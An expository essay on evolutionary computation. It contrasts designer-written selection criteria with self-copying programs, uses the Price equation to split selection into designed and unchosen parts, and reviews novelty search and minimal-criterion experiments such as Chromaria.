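# Designed Selection Criteria and Darwinian Replication in Open-Ended Algorithms

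## Who decides which programs are copied

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that holds a population of candidate solutions, copies some of them with random changes, discards others, and repeats. Researchers tried the first versions in the 1950s, and by the mid-1990s the approach had its own journals and conferences (Altenberg, *Evolutionary Computation*, 2016). Engineers use it where they cannot work out a good design from first principles. *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, by Eiben and Smith, gives the example of a radio antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. The algorithm generated and tested thousands of designs, many with shapes that an expert would be unlikely to draw, and one of them became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

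An open-ended algorithm is a search process meant to keep producing new and more complex results without a final goal. It is modelled on the living world, where evolution has produced new kinds of organism for some four billion years. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) describe the phenomenon as the ongoing creative production of novelty, and report that a workshop at York found no single test for it. One system may keep generating new adaptations, another may keep generating more complex individuals, and a third may get better at evolving. Because a trivial program can produce different but statistically identical objects forever, Packard and colleagues also want the novelty to be "interesting", a word they admit is vague.

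Some open-ended algorithms use a designed criterion, a rule the designer sets for which candidates the system keeps and copies. In other systems, the candidates are programs that copy themselves, and those that copy well fill the memory whether or not the designer wanted them. Both arrangements change what the programs in the population tend to do, but a designed criterion gives the designer more control over that change.

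### The loop

Altenberg describes the algorithm's typical structure. The algorithm draws a random population from the search space, which is the set of all possible candidates. It then scores each candidate with an objective function, which measures how close the candidate comes to a desired outcome. A selection operator uses these scores to pick parents. Variation operators then produce new candidates through mutation, which randomly changes one parent, or crossover, which combines parts of two. The algorithm evaluates the new candidates and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition.

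Eiben and Smith give an example in which an algorithm searches for a formula that fits a set of data. The population holds 100 formulas. Each formula's score is the inverse of its total prediction error, and the algorithm picks 50 parents with probability proportional to score. It pairs them at random, swaps pieces within each pair to make two offspring, and mutates the offspring. The 50 parents and their 50 offspring form the next generation.

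A formula in this population plays no part in copying itself. It is data in memory that other code scores, copies or deletes, and Altenberg stresses that this code is entirely separate from the candidates. In an organism these functions are interdependent, because the molecular machinery that copies the genome is itself a product of the genome. Artificial life researchers, who build computational ecologies, want to restore this interdependence by having reproduction, mutation and fitness emerge from the running system, with no separate module for each.

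*Creativity in Evolution*, by Taylor, calls a designed fitness function extrinsic and the selection among self-replicating programs intrinsic. Under intrinsic selection, programs compete for a limited resource such as memory or processor time, and a program's success depends on which other programs are around it. A well-known example is Tierra, a block of memory in which short programs copy themselves. Its builder, Thomas Ray, deliberately avoided a preset fitness function. In a passage that Taylor (2014) quotes in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, Ray writes that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection".

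### Why natural selection does not settle the matter

It is tempting to say that only the self-copying systems contain real natural selection. The standard account of natural selection does not support this. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps its most commonly cited summary:

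1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations, so fitness is heritable.

The population evolves as long as these conditions hold. Lewontin points out that they don't specify a mechanism of inheritance or why some types leave more offspring than others. Natural selection doesn't even require scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria growing in an excess of broth undergo it if one divides faster.

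Dog breeding meets all three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others because the breeder lets them mate. The conditions also hold for a population of desert plants, where drought affects which plants leave more offspring. The loop of an evolutionary algorithm meets them too, and Altenberg notes that its selection operators may be the same ones farmers use, such as culling. Since the three conditions don't distinguish breeding from evolution in the wild, it is more useful to ask what determines the number of copies.

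Lewontin describes a test-tube experiment that falls between selection by a breeder and selection by the natural environment. Spiegelman and colleagues gave RNA molecules a supply of building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Mutants appeared that copied faster than the original under particular conditions. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes; without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The experimenters chose the mixture, but they did not have to pick out the resistant molecules, because resistance itself led to more copies.

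*Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, a review of laboratory work on roundworms, distinguishes artificial selection from natural selection in the laboratory by what the investigator knows. The investigator knows the target in artificial selection, but under natural selection any feature that raises fitness in the laboratory environment should spread, including features nobody thought of.

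Neither arrangement guarantees open-endedness. Turney (2020), in *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life*, observes that variation, heredity and differential fitness are enough for evolution but, judging by artificial life so far, not for evolution that keeps producing fundamentally new things. Researchers do not yet know what else is needed.

### Scores and copies

The word "fitness" causes confusion because two fields use it for different quantities. Altenberg explains that in evolutionary computation it is shorthand for the value of the objective function, while in population genetics it means the expected number of offspring. Eiben and Smith describe the difference as one of timing, because biologists observe fitness after reproduction, whereas an algorithm computes it beforehand and uses it to drive reproduction.

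Here, "score" means the value that the algorithm computes, and "realised fitness" means the number of copies a candidate actually leaves, whatever its score. Turney's simulation shows how much the two can differ. Patterns of cells compete in pairs on a grid, and the pattern that gains more live cells wins. Growth on the grid only improves a pattern's record of wins, though it looks like reproduction. Code outside the game reads that record and makes the copies.

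A selection method converts scores into numbers of copies, and different methods can give very different results from the same scores. For example, if four candidates score 10, 9, 2 and 1 and there is room for four copies, proportionate selection, which allots copies in proportion to score, gives them about 1.8, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.2 copies on average. Truncation selection keeps only the top part of the ranking. If it keeps the top half and shares the places equally, the candidates get 2, 2, 0 and 0 copies. If it keeps only the top quarter, they get 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the second candidate gets no copies despite scoring nine-tenths as well as the first.

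Lichocki, Keller and Floreano showed that reproductive success is proportional to score only under proportionate selection, then tested whether this affects what evolves. They evolved a population of 500 two-agent teams for 1,000 generations. Each agent began with one performance point and could keep it or give it to its partner. With the rules for earning points unchanged, the selection method and its settings affected how often a division of labour evolved, in which one agent gave its point away and the other kept its own. A designer's scoring rule therefore only partly determines which programs are copied. Floreano and Keller (2014) later compared the five most common selection methods in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution* and called the selection method a key but often neglected component of such models.

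### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a compact way to connect copies with traits. His equation gives the change in a population's average trait over one generation. In the form that *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* uses, with slightly different symbols, it reads:

**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wδ) / w̄**

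- **z** is a parent's trait value, which can be any number: a body length, or 1 for "has the habit" and 0 for "lacks it".
- **z̄** is the average of z over the parents, and **Δz̄** is the offspring average minus the parent average.
- **w** is a parent's realised fitness, the number of copies it leaves, and **w̄** is the average of w.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of copies and trait. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer.
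- **δ** is the difference between the average trait of a parent's offspring and the parent's own trait. Mutation is one source of it.
- **E** means the average over all parents, so E(wδ) counts each parent's δ in proportion to the copies it leaves.

The derivation starts from the offspring average, which is the total of w(z + δ) divided by the total of w, or E(wz)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄. Subtracting z̄ turns the first term into (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄, whose numerator is the covariance of w and z. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) measures fitness relative to the average, so that w̄ equals 1 and drops out, and calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

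The derivation requires no assumptions about biology, and this has drawn complaints. Van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer's plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and yields no predictions by itself, but replies that a child learning football needs exactly that answer, and that the equation provides a general definition of selection. Such a definition is useful for comparing algorithms with ecologies because it applies to both without change.

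Choosing which individuals breed does not always determine what evolves. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020) bred three lines of medaka, a small fish, for six generations. They bred the largest mature fish in the Large line, the smallest in the Small line, and fish chosen without regard to size in a control line. To measure the strength of selection, they weighted each breeder by its number of surviving offspring, because a breeder with few surviving young adds little to the next generation. This measurement corresponds to the equation's covariance term. The Large line grew larger, but the Small line ended up statistically indistinguishable from the control line. Sampling error and genetic drift could not explain the mismatch. In the equation, whatever kept the Small line from responding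 to selection belongs to the transmission term.

Drift is random change in how common a trait is, without selection for or against it. Realised fitness includes luck, so a covariance from a single generation may be due entirely to drift. Suppose half of a population of four has some trait, and each of four new copies comes from a parent picked at random. The trait's share falls to a quarter or less about 31% of the time. In a population of 400, the same fall would be close to impossible. Gardner removes chance from the selection term by replacing each parent's actual number of copies with its expected number, averaged over possible outcomes.

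### Copies from the criterion and copies from the program

Now suppose that a program can get copies in two ways, and write

**w = g + h**

where g is the number of copies that the designed criterion assigns to the program, and h is the number that the program obtains by its own action. Covariances add, so

**Cov(w, z) = Cov(g, z) + Cov(h, z)**

and selection on the trait splits into a chosen part and an unchosen part.

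The split into g and h is an illustration, and the mathematics allows others. Gardner describes two other ways to divide the same covariance, both from the study of altruism. One separates the effect of an individual's trait on its own fitness from the effects of its social partners' traits. The other separates differences between groups from differences within them. All of these divisions are mathematically correct, and which one is useful depends on the question. The split into g and h is useful for asking how much of the selection the designer wrote.

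In an example with four programs, two take extra memory whenever they can (z = 1) and two do not (z = 0). Parents disappear after copying, and the copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero.

| Program | Takes extra memory, z | Copies from the criterion, g | Copies by its own action, h | Total, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

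Without self-copying, only g contributes to the number of copies. The next generation has four programs, one of which takes extra memory, so the average of z falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The equation gives the same drop, since Cov(g, z) is −0.25 and the mean number of copies is 1.

With self-copying, the next generation has eight programs, and five of them take extra memory, so the average rises to 0.625. The criterion has not changed and still selects against taking extra memory, with Cov(g, z) at −0.25. But Cov(h, z) is +0.5, so the total is +0.25, and dividing by the new mean of 2 gives a rise of 0.125.

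The result changes with other values of h. If C and D each copy themselves once, the two parts cancel and the average stays at 0.5. If all four programs copy themselves once, Cov(h, z) is zero and the average falls to 0.375. Self-copying then halves the effect of the criterion, because it doubles the total number of copies, but it does not reverse the direction. Reversal happens only if self-copying increases with the trait and the covariance is large enough to outweigh the effect of the criterion.

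Lewontin's survey includes a natural case of two opposing selection pressures. In the red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal hereditary particle multiplies at the expense of the normal one in the same cytoplasm, but a mould that carries only the abnormal particle dies. Selection among particles favours the abnormal one, while selection among whole organisms favours the normal one, and the mixture persists.

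Animal breeding also involves both designed and natural selection. According to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance*, Darwin held that natural selection would inevitably operate even in an environment that humans had made. *Deleterious alleles in the context of domestication, inbreeding, and selection* emphasizes that natural selection has very little room to act where breeders choose which animals will leave offspring. The two claims are compatible if natural selection has less effect as breeders gain more control over reproduction. Its effect need not reach zero, since a chosen animal can still fail to raise young.

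The boundary between g and h is less clear in software than in the table. The designer of a self-copying system writes the instruction set and the rule for clearing memory when it is full, and Taylor reports the argument that some of the reproduction process will always be the programmer's work. The two sources are also not always additive. In Avida, a descendant of Tierra, programs copy themselves but can copy faster by solving problems that the user sets, so the user's criterion changes the rate of self-copying.

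### Value pressure and anchors

Value pressure is a change in a population's goals or dispositions that occurs because some of them lead to more copies. "Values" here means tendencies to act in a certain way that a copy inherits from its parent. Programs C and D have such a tendency towards memory. The arithmetic does not depend on whether they want memory or have minds at all.

The word "because" in the definition means that a habit must cause copying, not just covary with it. The habit of taking memory could spread without causing any copies if it happened to occur in programs with a faster copying routine. An experimenter can test for this by switching the habit off in otherwise identical programs and counting the copies. If the number stays the same, there was no value pressure on the habit.

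An anchor is anything in a selection process that keeps evolved dispositions in line with the designer's purposes. In the first version of the example, the criterion is an anchor, assuming the designer wanted programs to leave spare memory alone. In the second version, the criterion still favors that disposition, but too weakly to maintain it.

An anchor can also fail when no program copies itself. Suppose the criterion rewards speed, and extra memory makes programs faster, so that g is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for A, B, C and D. The average then rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in one generation, and the chosen part accounts for the whole increase. That part is called "chosen" because a designer wrote the criterion, but the designer may not foresee which dispositions will satisfy it.

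This second kind of failure is the one to watch for when h is zero by construction. Novelty search, which keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, is an example. Its candidates cannot copy themselves, so any disposition that selection spreads among them must spread through g.

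## Novelty search: survival by being different

Novelty search rewards candidates only for being different, regardless of how well they perform the task. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, presented it both as a way to solve hard problems and as a simple kind of open-ended search that needs no artificial world of competing organisms. They proposed it because they thought the usual practice of rewarding progress towards a goal often prevents a search from reaching it.

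### Deception

Scoring candidates by their closeness to a goal works if the steps that lead to the goal also raise the score. If the route passes through candidates with low scores, selection discards them before they can produce descendants that get further. Researchers call this problem deception. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare it to a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together.

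Suppose an algorithm scores maze robots by how close to the exit they stop. One robot stops in a dead end 10 units from the exit, with a wall in between. The open route first leads away from the exit, to a point 40 units from it. A mutant that completes only this first stretch scores worse than its parent and leaves few copies or none, so its descendants rarely get to try the rest of the route. The population gathers in the dead end, which is a local optimum, a solution that scores better than all nearby alternatives but is not the best one.

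Engineers' remedies include making similar candidates share their scores, which protects variety, and training the population on a series of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley object that with shared scores, the search still follows a misleading score. Training on easier tasks requires the designer to know the intermediate steps in advance, and these are often unknown for an ambitious goal.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) also make the broader claim, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, that the more ambitious a goal is, the less it helps a search to measure closeness to that goal. They support this with Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, often starting from pictures others published. Visitors have bred recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, but the close ancestors of these pictures mostly look like something else. Visitors who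 set out to breed a particular object often fail. The chapter also cites Woolley and Stanley's experiments in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, where the same algorithm could not effectively re-evolve Picbreeder's pictures once they became its targets.

Picbreeder is good evidence that a search can succeed without a shared goal. It is weaker evidence that a search can succeed without human judgement, because people made every selection according to their own tastes. The claim about deception depends on the definition. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the score will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Objective-based search therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition, and the open question is how many problems are deceptive. Some researchers think the field has exaggerated the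 importance of deception, while Darrell Whitley concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging.

### How the algorithm works

Novelty search keeps the usual loop and changes only the score.

The designer first chooses a behaviour characterisation, the features of behaviour that the algorithm uses to compare candidates. These features form a list of numbers, so each candidate is a point in a "behaviour space". For a maze robot, the list might contain just the two coordinates where it stops. Many control programs bring the robot to the same stopping place, and they all count as one behaviour. Lehman and Stanley rely on this to keep the search feasible, because a maze has far fewer distinguishable stopping places than there are possible programs.

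The designer also chooses a distance between behaviours, such as the straight-line distance between two stopping places. The algorithm then calculates how sparse the behaviour space is around each candidate:

**ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k**

Here x is the candidate and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour in behaviour space, so the sparseness ρ(x) is the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. A candidate with a high sparseness has done something that few others have done.

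The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared. A candidate enters the archive if its sparseness exceeds a threshold. In the 2008 experiments, Lehman and Stanley started the threshold at 3.0. The algorithm lowered it by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry and raised it by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that time. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score.

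Finally, the algorithm selects the candidates with the highest sparseness as parents. It takes them from the population and uses the archive only for comparison. It cannot direct offspring towards an empty region of behaviour space, because it mutates the parents at random and must run the offspring to determine their behaviour.

A two-legged robot illustrates why novelty search might solve a problem without selecting for progress towards a solution. Early candidates all fall over. A score for distance favours the robot that falls farthest forward, but lunging may not lead to walking. Novelty search favours new ways of falling, and once the population has tried the easy ones, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

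### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in two mazes. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to obstacles and four that indicate the direction of the goal. It has 400 time steps and succeeds if it stops within five units of the goal. Both mazes have dead ends that lead towards the goal. In the hard maze, a search has to go through much lower-scoring candidates before it finds a solution.

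The robot's controller is a neural network evolved by a method called NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley compared three versions with the same settings. Each had a population of 250 and a limit of 250,000 evaluations per run, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt at the maze. The objective-based version scored robots by how close they came to the goal, novelty search scored them by how sparse the other stopping places were around their own, and a control version assigned scores at random.

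In the second task, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible from its starting point, and a fall ended the attempt. Its only sensors registered whether each foot touched the ground. The objective-based version scored the squared distance travelled, while novelty search compared the positions of the robots' centres of mass at one-second intervals. The task has no finish line, so the results are given as distances rather than as success counts or the number of evaluations needed to succeed.

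| Task | Runs per method | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 | 40 solved, after 18,274 evaluations on average | 40 solved, after 56,334 on average | 21 solved |
| Hard maze | 40 | 39 solved, after 35,109 on average | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Walking | 50 | 4.04 m on average, best 13.7 m | 2.88 m on average, best 6.8 m | not tested |

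The result is clearest in the hard maze, where scoring networks by closeness to the goal did no better than scoring them at random. In all three versions, NEAT makes similar networks share their scores, a standard way to protect variety, so the objective-based version failed even with that protection.

The walking result is less lopsided. Only three of the 50 objective-based runs produced a robot that walked more than four metres, which was about the average distance for novelty search, but the distances in the novelty runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres. Novelty search also used more information, because it had the robot's position at every second while the objective-based version had only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley argue that a fitness score could not have used the extra positions without favouring a particular style of walking.

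They report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze result with a different evolutionary algorithm. In his experiments, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with closeness to the goal found more exact solutions. Lehman and Stanley later generated 360 random mazes and ran each method ten times on each maze, evolving small programs instead of networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the alternatives. But every method did worse as the shortest path to the goal grew longer, and beyond a length of 80 the methods reliably solved hardly any mazes.

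### Why a behaviour loses its advantage as it spreads

A candidate's novelty score depends on what other candidates do. Suppose that behaviour is a single number, k is 2, and the archive is empty. Four candidates have behaviours 0, 1, 2 and 10. The nearest neighbours of the candidate at 10 are at distances 8 and 9, so it scores 8.5. Then two more candidates land at 10 and 11. The original candidate at 10 now has its nearest neighbours at distances 0 and 1, so its score falls to 0.5.

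| Behaviour | Score among four | Score among six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 (new) | | 0.5 |
| 11 (new) | | 1 |

The maze experiments used squared distances, which would turn 8.5 into 72.5 but leave both rankings the same.

Suppose selection is proportionate and offspring behave exactly like their parents. Among the four, the candidate at 10 makes up a quarter of the population but gets 68% of the copies. Among the six, the candidates at 10 and 11 make up half of the population but get only a third. If z is 1 for behaviour near 10 and 0 otherwise, Cov(g, z) changes from positive to negative, although the scoring rule and the behaviour stay the same.

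Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, because a type's advantage shrinks as the type becomes common. Lehman and Stanley point to the same pattern in nature, where some animals prefer mates with rare features. Female guppies, for example, prefer unfamiliar males.

Nothing comparable automatically holds back a successful self-copying program. If a quarter of the programs copy themselves twice as fast as the rest, their share rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and then 73% over three rounds, and they still copy twice as fast. A shortage of memory limits the total number of programs but need not change their relative copying speeds. Other programs may eventually remove the advantage, as in Tierra, where parasites and immune hosts evolved in cycles, but that depends on what evolves. In novelty search, the scoring rule itself makes common behaviour unrewarding, so value pressure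 towards any one measured behaviour tends to weaken as that behaviour spreads.

The archive prolongs the effect, because without it a behaviour would become valuable again as soon as it disappeared from the population. With archived candidates at 10 and 11, a newcomer at 10 scores at most 0.5 even if no candidate in the current population is nearby. Still, sparseness is relative, and the search can return to behaviours it has already explored. In the table, the candidates at 0 and 2 end up with the highest scores although their behaviours are not new.

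Researchers often say that the archive helps by preventing this kind of backtracking. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that the archive can instead enable backtracking, which is often desirable. They see a key benefit of the archive as offsetting biases in exploration, such as those caused by a poorly chosen distance. The archive does not always need to be complete. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, after 38,324 evaluations on average.

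The argument from frequency applies only to what the behaviour characterisation measures, which in the maze is the robot's stopping place. A habit of following walls, or of taking extra memory like programs C and D in the earlier example, could spread to every robot without lowering any score, provided the robots still stopped in different places. If the habit helped robots reach new places, it would keep getting them copied. Network size is a real example of an unmeasured trait. Neither score included it, but the successful networks in the medium maze averaged 24.6 connections under novelty search and 66.7 under objective-based search. Part of this gap may be because the objective-based runs took longer, which gave NEAT more time to add connections.

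A tendency to produce new behaviour can also keep its advantage as it spreads through the whole population, because candidates that share it do not behave alike. Suppose a parent at 10 in the population of six has offspring five units away, at 5 or 15. They would score 3.5 or 4.5, whereas an offspring that stayed at 10 would score 0. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports experiments in which novelty search favoured lineages with this tendency.

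### What the designer still decides

Novelty search has no target behaviour, but the designer's choices still strongly affect what it finds. The most important choice is the measure. *Agent Spaces* (2021) treats novelty search as a family of methods, one for each way of turning candidates into behaviours. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) point out that the designer has to know which features of behaviour matter for the task, but need not know how they matter.

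Kistemaker and Whiteson demonstrated this on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where the search starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. With position as the behaviour, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. They then folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that mirror-image positions, which offer the same prospects, counted as the same behaviour. The average fell to 27,427. Folding the grid along the other diagonal gives a behaviour space of the same size, but the goal then counts as the same behaviour as the start, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

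Lehman and Stanley found something similar in the hard maze. A coarse measure that distinguished only 16 areas slowed the search to 117,107 evaluations on average, but novelty search still solved the maze consistently. Using distance from the goal as the behaviour was more harmful, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That measure treats all places at the same distance from the goal as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of the maze, so a robot that ends in a dead end can make a useful stepping stone elsewhere count as less novel.

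The designer also builds the task world, including the walls, the physics, the time limit and the sensors that point to the goal. The encoding also matters because NEAT starts with small networks, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones. The algorithm still does all the copying, and the experimenter still checks each candidate against the goal to decide when to stop.

The design does not specify which behaviours appear, in what order, how candidates produce them, or how good they are. A clumsy walk or a fall can score as well as a good walk. The novelty score alone therefore constrains the search only weakly. In the enclosed maze, most of the constraint comes from the walls and from defining behaviour as the place where a candidate stops. With both in place, a search that keeps reaching new places is likely to reach the goal.

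Some critics say that novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective normally describes an area of the search space, whereas novelty favours no fixed area, and what counts as novel changes as the search proceeds. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that the archive as a whole shows the objective of covering the space with points that are not too close together. In a simplified version with five unbounded numbers per candidate, Wiegand found that coverage stopped improving within 500 generations, even though there was always more space to explore.

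This evidence for convergence is tentative. Wiegand infers convergence partly from a rising estimate of how far apart the archived points are, but describes that estimate as half the largest distance between any two points. If that description is meant literally, a rising value could mean that the archive is still spreading. Whether or not the archive converges, novelty search has a designed criterion even though it has no target.

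### Getting lost in large spaces

A common objection is that there are too many ways to be different, most of them useless. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) states that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. A robot could then be novel by wandering off into empty space in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 when the maze was enclosed. Objective-based search did no better, solving the open version in 2 of 100 runs.

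A large number of measurements does not always cause this problem. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per attempt, giving a behaviour space of 400 dimensions, and novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze without a significant loss of performance. They suggest that NEAT helps because chaotic behaviour usually requires larger networks, which appear later. Kistemaker and Whiteson instead argue that extra measurements add little in the hard maze because a robot's positions at different times are highly correlated. In the medium maze, where the correlation is lower, recording eight positions worked worse than recording one. But their explanation is incomplete, because eight positions worked better than one in a star-shaped maze with a similarly low correlation.

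Irrelevant measurements clearly hurt the search in their grid experiment. Each candidate consisted of four points, and only the first had to reach the goal. When the behaviour characterisation included two irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs failed to find a solution within two million evaluations, and with three, 29 failed. *BR-NS* (2021) notes that in spaces with many dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are often almost equally far away, which makes distance a poor measure of novelty.

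Many researchers respond by partly restoring the goal. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds a fitness objective to novelty search because vast behaviour spaces and irrelevant dimensions can make novelty alone perform poorly. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) uses several objectives to drive the search, and novelty to choose which candidates reproduce and which are discarded. These combinations focus the search, but a deceptive objective can mislead it again. Lehman and Stanley also tried a more limited restriction, minimal criteria novelty search, which gives a novelty score of zero to any candidate that fails a basic test.

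## Minimal criteria: survival by passing a threshold

To have descendants, an organism only has to live long enough to reproduce. It does not have to be the best of its kind or the most unusual. Every ancestor of every living thing met this requirement, in forms as different as bacteria and whales. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley proposed basing an algorithm on this fact. A minimal criterion is a threshold that a candidate must pass to reproduce, with no reward for exceeding it. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley liken evolution under such a rule to a tinkerer who keeps discovering new ways to do the same thing.

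Survival by passing a threshold leaves out part of natural selection. In nature, organisms that pass can still differ in how many offspring they leave. Lewontin's two strains of bacteria both survive and divide, but the one that divides faster takes over. A minimal criterion in software can remove that difference by giving every passing candidate the same opportunity to reproduce. Soros and colleagues therefore offer the idea as another way to view evolution and do not claim that it replaces the usual account based on fitness.

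They also point out that when other code makes the copies, the criterion can be any task, such as finding a way through a maze, and need not be self-copying. In the notation used earlier, h then stays at zero and all copies come from g.

### A threshold added to novelty search

Lehman and Stanley first used the idea in minimal criteria novelty search, to keep novelty search from exploring large spaces unproductively. The algorithm gives a score of zero to any candidate that fails to meet a minimal standard of competence, such as staying inside the maze, and ranks the rest by novelty.

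In the earlier example with behaviours 0, 1, 2 and 10, the candidate at 10 had a score of 8.5 and received 68% of the copies under proportionate selection. If 10 lies outside the maze, that candidate's score falls to zero and the other three share all the copies, with 37.5% each for the candidates at 0 and 2 and 25% for the one at 1.

In two maze tasks, Lehman and Stanley found that this method evolved solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. But it has two known weaknesses. First, a suitable criterion can be hard to choose, because it has to rule out useless behaviour without ruling out odd-looking candidates that lead to solutions. Second, the search may need a starting candidate that already passes. If the whole population fails, every score is zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing parents, so the experimenter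 may have to evolve a starting candidate separately.

A later variant, progressive minimal criteria novelty search, addresses both problems by using a threshold on an ordinary fitness score. The threshold starts at the lowest possible score, so every individual passes at first, and then rises at a rate that depends on how well the current population scores. The designer doesn't have to write a special criterion, but the search again relies on a measure of progress towards the goal. If that measure is deceptive, a rising threshold could discard the same stepping stones as an ordinary objective-based search does.

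### A world with no competition

Minimal criteria novelty search still favours the most novel of the candidates that pass. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) introduced Chromaria, an artificial world without this preference, to test the hypothesis that open-ended evolution requires a non-trivial minimal criterion, of which copying oneself is only one possible example.

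A Chromarian is a coloured two-dimensional shape that moves over a coloured surface. To reproduce, it must plant itself on ground whose colours resemble its own. It has a compass and 100 colour sensors, half under its body and half in front. An evolved neural network uses these inputs to control its turning, its speed and when it tries to plant. A second evolved network generates its body.

When a Chromarian tries to plant, the program sorts the pixels of its body into eight basic colours, does the same for the ground around its sensors, and compares the proportions. If the match is good enough, the Chromarian freezes in place and its body becomes part of the ground. If the match is too poor or the Chromarian never tries to plant, the program removes it, and it leaves no offspring.

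The first Chromarian starts in the middle of the world and has to reach the colourful border, which is the only suitable place to plant at first. Each later one starts on top of its parent. Planting attempts in the first 25 time steps don't count, so a newcomer can't pass without moving. As more Chromarians plant, their bodies provide new colours for others to match.

Successful planters join the end of a queue that holds up to 100 parents. The parent at the front produces an offspring and then usually goes to the back. If the queue is full, the oldest parent leaves when a new one joins. Everyone who passes eventually reproduces, and a perfect match gets no more turns than a barely adequate one. Chromaria also illustrates the need for a suitable first organism, which Soros and Stanley had to find with a preliminary search.

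### How strict the criterion should be

Because the required match in Chromaria is a single number, Soros and colleagues could vary it without changing anything else in the world. In 2016 they reported 50 runs, all starting from the same individual. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. They used thresholds of 75% (forgiving), 87.5% (moderate) and 95% (strict). In a control condition, every individual had an offspring whatever it did.

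To measure diversity, every 250 reproductions they sorted the parents in the queue into 216 bins by the proportions of red, green and blue in their bodies. They then counted the separate clusters that the occupied bins formed. They also counted the bins that had been occupied at any time during the run.

| Required match | Runs | Average number of clusters | Bins occupied during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
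| 95% | 10 | 1.34 | 51 |
| 87.5% | 20 | 2.24 | 178.5 |
| 75% | 10 | 8.59 | 216 |
| No criterion | 10 | 12.16 | 216 |

Under the strict threshold, the world hardly changed. The first Chromarian was mostly magenta and blue, and few descendants could differ from those colours and still find a match. Under the moderate threshold, the parents at any one time were almost as similar to each other as in the strict runs, but over a whole run they covered more than three times as many bins. The forgiving threshold produced the widest range of behaviours.

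A strict criterion can still let many candidates reproduce. In every condition with a criterion, the rate of successful planting rose steadily and roughly doubled. A threshold allows such a rise, unlike truncation selection, which always rejects a fixed share of the population however good its members are. Soros and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that behaviour improved, but some of it may have come from changes in the world, since every successful planter adds ground that later Chromarians can match.

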